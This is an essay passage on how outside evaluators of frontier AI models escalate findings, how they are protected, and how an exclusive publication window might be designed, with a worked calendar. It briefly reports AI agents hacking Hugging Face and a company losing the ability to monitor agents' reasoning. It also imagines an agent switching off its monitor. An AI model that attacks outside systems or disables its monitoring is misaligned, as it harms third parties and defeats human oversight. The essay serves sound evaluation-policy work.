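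Evaluators can also take unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members may be able to overrule managers. But the members must be independent enough to be willing to do so, and someone must decide in advance which findings are serious enough to escalate. An evaluator who has left may also not learn until her next visit that the company did nothing.

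The last of the four routes is to tell a government body, which could investigate or order a remedy. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving it a largely unredacted report, but only in cases such as likely lawbreaking or an imminent threat to safety. This is the only route the company doesn't control, so companies may refuse to admit evaluators who can use it, which is a real drawback while the arrangements are voluntary.

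Charnock and colleagues recommend going first to the senior employee and the board, and later to government if they fail to solve a serious problem. This order gives the company a chance to fix the problem, but each step takes time. The order also leaves out the people most at risk. In the Medicare case the victim happened to be a government, but when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim was a private company. A right to warn affected outsiders directly, after giving the developer a few days to do so itself, would fix this omission.

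Regular public reports are too slow for this purpose. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish at least quarterly. California's SB 53 also sets a quarterly default for reporting assessments of catastrophic risk from companies' internal use of AI. OpenAI took about three months to email Australia. The EU code limits holding back findings to 30 business days, but it binds only the companies that sign it and doesn't require evaluators to report.

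Evaluators may also have legal rights as whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing to the authorities. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to preserve those rights and to protect evaluators from retaliation by the developer or their own employer. Companies may worry about liability, and it is hard to define which information these rights should cover.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

These protections are for evaluators, who often depend on employees to tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report.

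Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that the company told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express reprints in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

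OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three fired researchers had described. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety group.

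Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the details. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a well-meaning evaluator. Balesni's fear that OpenAI would use the firings to cut off METR has not come true so far, since the company signed an agreement with METR in November.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones (CNBC, 2026). He is not a neutral witness, but the worry is easy to understand when a company dismisses its main contact with an evaluator and doesn't say publicly what he did wrong. OpenAI could reduce that worry by giving staff a written list of what they may tell evaluators. Without one, an employee who knew about the Medicare breach in August and wanted to mention it to the METR researchers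 then visiting OpenAI might have had to guess whether that was part of the job or a reason to be fired.

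## How an exclusive window for AI evaluators would work

A rule that only excluded other researchers would have helped METR little in the evaluations it has completed. So a developer and an evaluator writing the first exclusive window for a frontier AI model would have to agree on much more than its length, starting with whom it excludes.

### Whom the window would keep out

A telescope's exclusive year protects an observer from other astronomers, who could otherwise download the images. It is less obvious whom a window for AI evaluators should exclude, because another evaluator inside the same company, an academic outside it, or the developer's own researchers might publish first.

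Each evaluator's exclusive window has to be limited to the question that team is asking. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will test four claims at OpenAI, including that training did not encourage models to undermine their developer's safeguards. METR is to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. These subjects overlap, so if OpenAI had promised Apollo exclusive rights to "alignment", METR could not have started. A promise limited to Apollo's four claims would have let both teams work, and any dispute would have been limited to one claim.

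An exclusive window should not restrict anyone who uses the public product. It can reasonably cover internal documents, unreleased versions and raw logs, since outsiders don't have these anyway. But if a university lab finds the same flaw as the evaluator through an ordinary paid account, it should be free to publish. Otherwise, a company would be tempted to use the evaluator's window as a reason to silence its customers.

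The evaluator's main rivals are the developer's own researchers, who hold all the data and can start before any outsider. Banning the developer from publishing anything would do harm because customers need test results on launch day, but a narrower promise would be enough. The developer could publish its own tests at any time and use the evaluator's findings at once to repair the model, but it could not summarise or rebut those findings until the evaluator's report was out. The institute that runs the Webb telescope accepts a similar limit. Its staff may use closed data to operate the telescope but not for research.

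### When the clock starts

An astronomer's exclusive year with Webb data begins when calibrated images reach the archive, so slow processing doesn't shorten it. For an evaluator, the closest equivalent would be a window that starts on the day she has everything the developer promised, including a working connection to a fixed version of the model. If the window started when she signed the contract, a slow developer could use it up. The investigators of the Hugging Face hack got a fuller set of transcripts only on their third visit.

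"Everything" needs a written definition, because a good evaluator will keep asking for more. Kalkar and colleagues propose a plan that could supply one. Before testing begins, the evaluator records the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence she needs. She documents and justifies any later change. The plan is meant to let an overseer judge whether her requests are proportionate, but it would also serve as the list of what the developer must deliver. The window would start once the developer had delivered every item. Later requests would not restart it, but a developer that took more than, say, three days to answer one would have to extend the window by the extra days.

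Keeping the model version fixed during the window is difficult. Charnock and colleagues, in their January 2026 paper on outside access, warn that a model can change a lot in the twenty business days before release, so evaluators may test something rather different from what customers get. Restarting the window for each new version could extend it indefinitely. It seems better for evaluators to finish testing the version they have, repeat a small set of tests on the final one, and state which version each result came from.

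### How long it lasts

The same January paper offers a scale that could help set the window's length. It defines three access levels by what evaluators can do with a model, what the developer tells them and how long they get. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | When it may fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
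| AL1 (black-box) | Question it, including versions saved during training and one without safety training; read its chain of thought; switch off the filters around it | Its standing instructions, which dangerous topics its training data covered, how its safeguards work | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Train it further on their own data; see the probability it gives to each possible next word | How the developer ran its own tests; tool settings | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in abilities |
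| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change its internal activity; test the filters separately | A breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and test transcripts | More than 20 business days | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results |

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire. This access was fairly close to AL1. As of January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, and of no developer that had allowed evaluators more than twenty business days.

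In one to three weeks, they argue, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new methods or rerun tests that failed. Deeper access can make up for some of the missing time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who can only ask and read would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing that answer. If she can see the model's probabilities, she needs far fewer runs to estimate how likely it is to begin such an answer. This helps less with an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because it can go wrong in too many ways. Fuller information about the model can also help evaluators understand their results sooner, but it is less useful in a very short test that leaves little time to use it.

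An eight-week window seems sensible for AL1 or AL2, with twenty business days for testing, two weeks for writing and two weeks for review. AL3 might justify twelve weeks. Beyond that, the harm from another week's delay would probably outweigh the benefit of the extra work.

A year-long window, like those used for telescope data, would be far too long. Hurel and colleagues cite a case study of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, published on 11 December 2025. A year-long window starting that day would still be running in early December 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Even Hurel and colleagues' careful paper was behind in May 2026, when it gave GPT-5.2 as an example of the cutting edge a month after GPT-5.5 came out.

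A report that arrives three models late can't help anyone decide whether to use the model it describes. Its results can still be useful, since a gap in a company's monitoring may outlast several models and other teams can reuse a good test. But Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding should apply only to the version tested, and that someone must review it when the developer deploys an update.

In their GovAI paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay continuously, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. An exclusive window that lasted as long as the evaluators stayed would never close, so each window would have to cover the material for a single report. For shorter visits, the paper compares a fixed end date with a flexible one, under which evaluators stay until they have met agreed criteria. A flexible date lets them follow up unexpected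 findings, but it also gives a team with exclusive rights a reason to keep finding more work. The simplest answer is to let the team stay as long as the work requires but give rivals access on a date fixed at the start.

### What ends it early

The window should close when the team publishes, because the team has then received credit for its work. It should also close if the team gives up. Apollo declined to make a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it had too little time. If Apollo had held exclusive rights, the developer should have been free to offer the question to another team that day.

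An exclusive window should not restrict safety warnings. Hurel and colleagues want contracts to require evaluators to tell the developer about a dangerous ability within a set number of hours. Evaluators who need to go further and warn the board or a government should be able to do so, whatever the window's terms.

The GovAI paper also describes an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the assessment's purpose and dates. Charnock and colleagues think this might persuade more companies to take part, though they recognise that it lets a developer hide unfavourable findings. The clause would be much worse combined with an exclusive window, because if the developer blocked the report of the only team that had looked, nobody outside would know what the team had found. A developer that wants an exit clause should have to give up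 exclusivity, and one that uses the clause should have to admit another team.

### What opens at the end

When the window ends, an AI developer could give others access to the test results, the methods behind them, the transcripts and the model version, but there is a different obstacle to sharing each.

Results are the easiest to publish, apart from redactions. Methods are nearly as easy, but if a team publishes every test question, the next model may learn the answers from the web. The team could instead publish the design with some example questions and keep the rest for whoever repeats the test.

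Transcripts are harder because they may contain customers' data or working instructions for an attack. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators have policies for storing and keeping transcripts, and that contracts require them to destroy data. They also recommend banning evaluators from logging a model's output in ways that would help someone train a copy. These are sensible protections against theft, but an evaluator who has destroyed her transcripts has none to hand over when the window closes. The GovAI paper mentions escrow, in which a neutral third party holds sensitive notes. The evaluator could then delete her own copy while the third party kept a sealed one for checking.

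Access to the tested model version matters most, because nobody can rerun the tests without it. In the January paper, Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to keep access to the same version after newer models replace it, which they say also stops developers from reporting only their best runs. But developers retire models to free computers for newer ones, and Hurel and colleagues want evaluators' accounts to expire automatically because intruders can use forgotten accounts to get in. A developer could address both concerns by storing the old version and running it again for a few weeks when a team needs to check results. Developers should probably never give everyone access to versions without safeguards.

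In practice, "opening" would mean publishing the report and letting approved researchers see the rest, much as the University of Michigan does with the data from Meta's election study.

### Who reads what

Two proposals published in autumn 2026 cover what should be made public and when. In the GovAI paper, Charnock and colleagues compare four degrees of disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter, covering the scope, findings, evidence, limits and any recommendations the developer hasn't acted on. The developer would get a limited time to point out errors and a narrow right to redact sensitive information. It could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction mattered to her conclusions. The developer would then publish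 its own response, with a timetable for the changes it accepted and reasons for those it refused.

Kalkar and colleagues propose giving each audience a different amount of information about an evaluation. The company and the body that licenses evaluators would receive the full report, including confidential material, and so would a regulator or court if the findings required action. Anyone settling a dispute would get the parts relevant to it. A business that uses the model would learn how it performs in that business's setting but would not see the developer's trade secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers would receive anonymized patterns drawn from many evaluations. The public would get a formal statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations.

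The public tier gives readers only the overall result, so they can't judge whether the evaluators tried hard enough. The GovAI report would serve them much better. The evaluator would tell them whether a redaction mattered, but they couldn't check this against the missing text. Kalkar and colleagues would give the unredacted text to a body that can act on it, which is an advantage, although most places don't yet have such a body. The proposals fit together well enough, with a detailed public report every quarter and the complete record going to an overseer.

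### A calendar with invented dates

Suppose a developer finishes a model in the spring of 2027 and admits two evaluators, a nonprofit and a university lab, both to study whether agents built on the model can escape the company's monitoring. Each gets AL2 access to the same version.

| Date | What happens | Who is working on the material |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Both teams record their plans; the developer announces their names, the question and the dates | Nobody yet |
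| 5 April | The developer has delivered everything on the list, and the clock starts | Both teams |
| 30 April | Testing ends after 20 business days | Both teams |
| 14 May | Each team seals its draft with a neutral holder, sends it to the developer, and then reads the other's | Both teams |
| 28 May | The developer's ten business days for review run out | Both teams |
| 1 June | Both reports appear at the same hour, and the window closes | Approved researchers may apply |
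| 7 June to 2 July | A third team reruns the main tests on the same version | The checking team |
| 16 July | The checking team publishes | Approved researchers |

The announcement in March prevents anyone from withdrawing unnoticed. It would require little work from the evaluators, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out in advance what the team would assess, what it expected to publish and the conditions it would work under.

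Promises of equal access need to be checked. Sydney Von Arx said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If the nonprofit could interview engineers and the university lab could not, the nonprofit would have the better report regardless of the schedule.

The teams seal their drafts before they compare notes, so readers can see that each reached its conclusions alone. They then have two weeks to catch each other's mistakes and explain any disagreement. Meanwhile the developer can correct facts and ask for redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and silence counts as consent. If a team contests a redaction, the report still appears on 1 June with the passage blacked out and marked. A panel that took no part in the evaluation, like the one Kalkar and colleagues suggest for disputed findings, then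 decides whether to restore it.

Suppose that on 20 April the university lab finds that an agent can switch off the monitor. The lab tells the developer within a day. If the agent could have reached other organisations' systems, the developer has until 23 April to warn them, after which the lab may do so itself. If the flaw is still unfixed on 28 April, the lab may publish a short notice without technical details. The exclusive window still applies to the rest of the work. The lab's dated record shows who found the problem, so the lab doesn't lose credit by disclosing it early.

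The developer might also bring its launch forward to 18 May in response to a competitor's release. Customers would then need the findings before the planned joint release, so both teams would publish short summaries on launch day, after a quick check for secrets. The full reports would still come out on 1 June.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published their results on the same day, 27 August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. As competitors, they had reasons to be lenient or harsh, so the exercise is weak evidence about independence, but it shows that two organisations can agree on a publication date and keep to it. However, each had released a newer model by the time the results appeared.

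In the hypothetical calendar, the checking team reports 102 days after the clock starts. A one-year exclusive window, like those used for telescope data, would then have more than eight months left.

### The case for a window

The best argument for a window is that it could attract people who don't evaluate AI companies yet. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and Kalkar and colleagues cite work showing that many of them share social circles and ways of thinking with developers' staff. They worry about a "monoculture" and want teams with a wider range of skills, from interviewing to knowledge of particular industries. Universities have many such people but judge them largely by their papers. A doctoral student who spends months on security checks and test design needs some assurance that a better-staffed organisation won't publish the same result first.

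Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to pass security screening and training, and to have their security assessed before they get access. Much of this work is the same for a group of five as for a group of fifty, so it is a greater burden for small groups. A guaranteed share of the first publication would give them something in return.

But academics have taken part without such a guarantee. Two of the three groups that studied how people use Claude were university labs, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). This is encouraging, though these well-known labs may worry less about credit than an obscure one would.

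The other argument for exclusivity is that protected time improves the work. Hill and Stein's protein studies support this, since biologists who feared losing a race rushed their work. But an AI evaluator usually hurries because of the launch date, so twenty business days of non-exclusive access would help her much more than three days of exclusive access.

A promise that the developer won't pre-empt the evaluator has a firmer basis, because it addresses a problem that evaluators have had. Developers have summarised outside findings in their own launch documents, and Meta tried to publish its interpretation of the election study before the papers appeared.

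### The case against

METR, in its finished evaluations, and OpenAI's four assessors have had little reason to fear rivals. Scooping could become a risk if developers admit many more teams, and ITPro reports that OpenAI plans to keep working with several independent groups. But a rule against scooping would be easy to add once two teams had actually come into conflict.

Exclusivity would also make evaluators more dependent on the developer, because it is one more favour that the developer can grant or withhold. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a ban on evaluators working inside two developers at once is under discussion. If evaluators accepted that ban and also received exclusive windows, each developer could end up with a single evaluator that had no other company to examine. Neither side could then easily end the arrangement, but the evaluator would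 lose far more by doing so.

The developer could also choose a lenient evaluator and use the window to keep stricter ones out. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for ratings of their own securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency went to another. With an exclusive window, an AI developer wouldn't even need to go from one evaluator to another, and the arrangement would look like generosity towards research.

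Evaluators have close ties to AI developers, though nobody has shown that any current evaluator is lenient. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint projects with OpenAI, including tests of the company's own methods for preventing scheming. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Past collaboration gives evaluators useful knowledge, and Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour, but readers would have more reason to trust such a team if a second team examined the same evidence.

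The strongest objection is that a single team's errors would go unnoticed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure test results are informative about a model's behavior outside the test settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford added that the results become less accurate as systems grow more complex. According to the GovAI paper, METR and Redwood had to hand much of the analysis in the Hugging Face investigation to AI agents that were often unreliable. The amount of material left them little choice, but another team using different agents might have noticed different things.

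A second team adds more when it thinks differently from the first. Suppose each team has a 40 percent chance of missing a certain flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 16 percent. If half of each team's misses come from a shared blind spot, that chance rises to 25 percent. The monoculture that worries Kalkar and colleagues would waste a good part of the second team's effort, which is a reason to pair a nonprofit with a university lab rather than with another nonprofit whose staff have close ties to its own.

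### Other ways to share the first look

A window for one team is only one of several ways to divide up early access.

| Arrangement | What protects credit | When others can find mistakes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team with an exclusive window | Nobody else has the material | After the window, if the model and records survive | The team has no competition, and the developer chose it |
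| Several teams at once, with joint release | Nobody publishes first | During the work | It takes more of everyone's time, and the teams may share blind spots |
| Reserved first publication | Other researchers leave the main analysis to the producers | As soon as the data are out | The developer must be able to open the data |
| No window | Separate questions, or speed | Whenever the developer admits someone else | Teams that do overlap may rush |

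Reserved first publication suits research that uses data a developer can release, such as anonymous totals of how people use a model. The evaluators could publish the data as they went and reserve only the right to publish the main analysis first. A small field that relies on a few developers could probably enforce this custom, as the genome centres did in the 1990s, because its members are close, but that closeness also discourages them from criticising one another. The custom doesn't work for internal documents, because the developer won't open them to everybody.

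Evaluators currently have no exclusive window, which does little harm while each team has its own question. But if a developer gives two teams the same question without a common publication date, each has a reason to cut its testing short to publish first. The developer could remove that reason by setting a common date, without excluding anyone else.

Having several teams at once would give the public the most checking, but it would also take the most staff time and money. The developer's staff would have to answer everything twice, and the GovAI paper already raises concerns about the time that hosting one team takes. It suggests standard contracts and a dedicated coordinator, which would help. The checking team in the invented calendar would also need money, and it could hardly take it from the developer without raising doubts about its independence. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund,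 collected from the companies but run by a separate administrator, which would choose and pay the evaluators and keep a reserve for outside panels. Nobody seems to have set up such a fund yet, so for now a third team would probably depend on a charity, a government or the goodwill of the company whose model it was checking.
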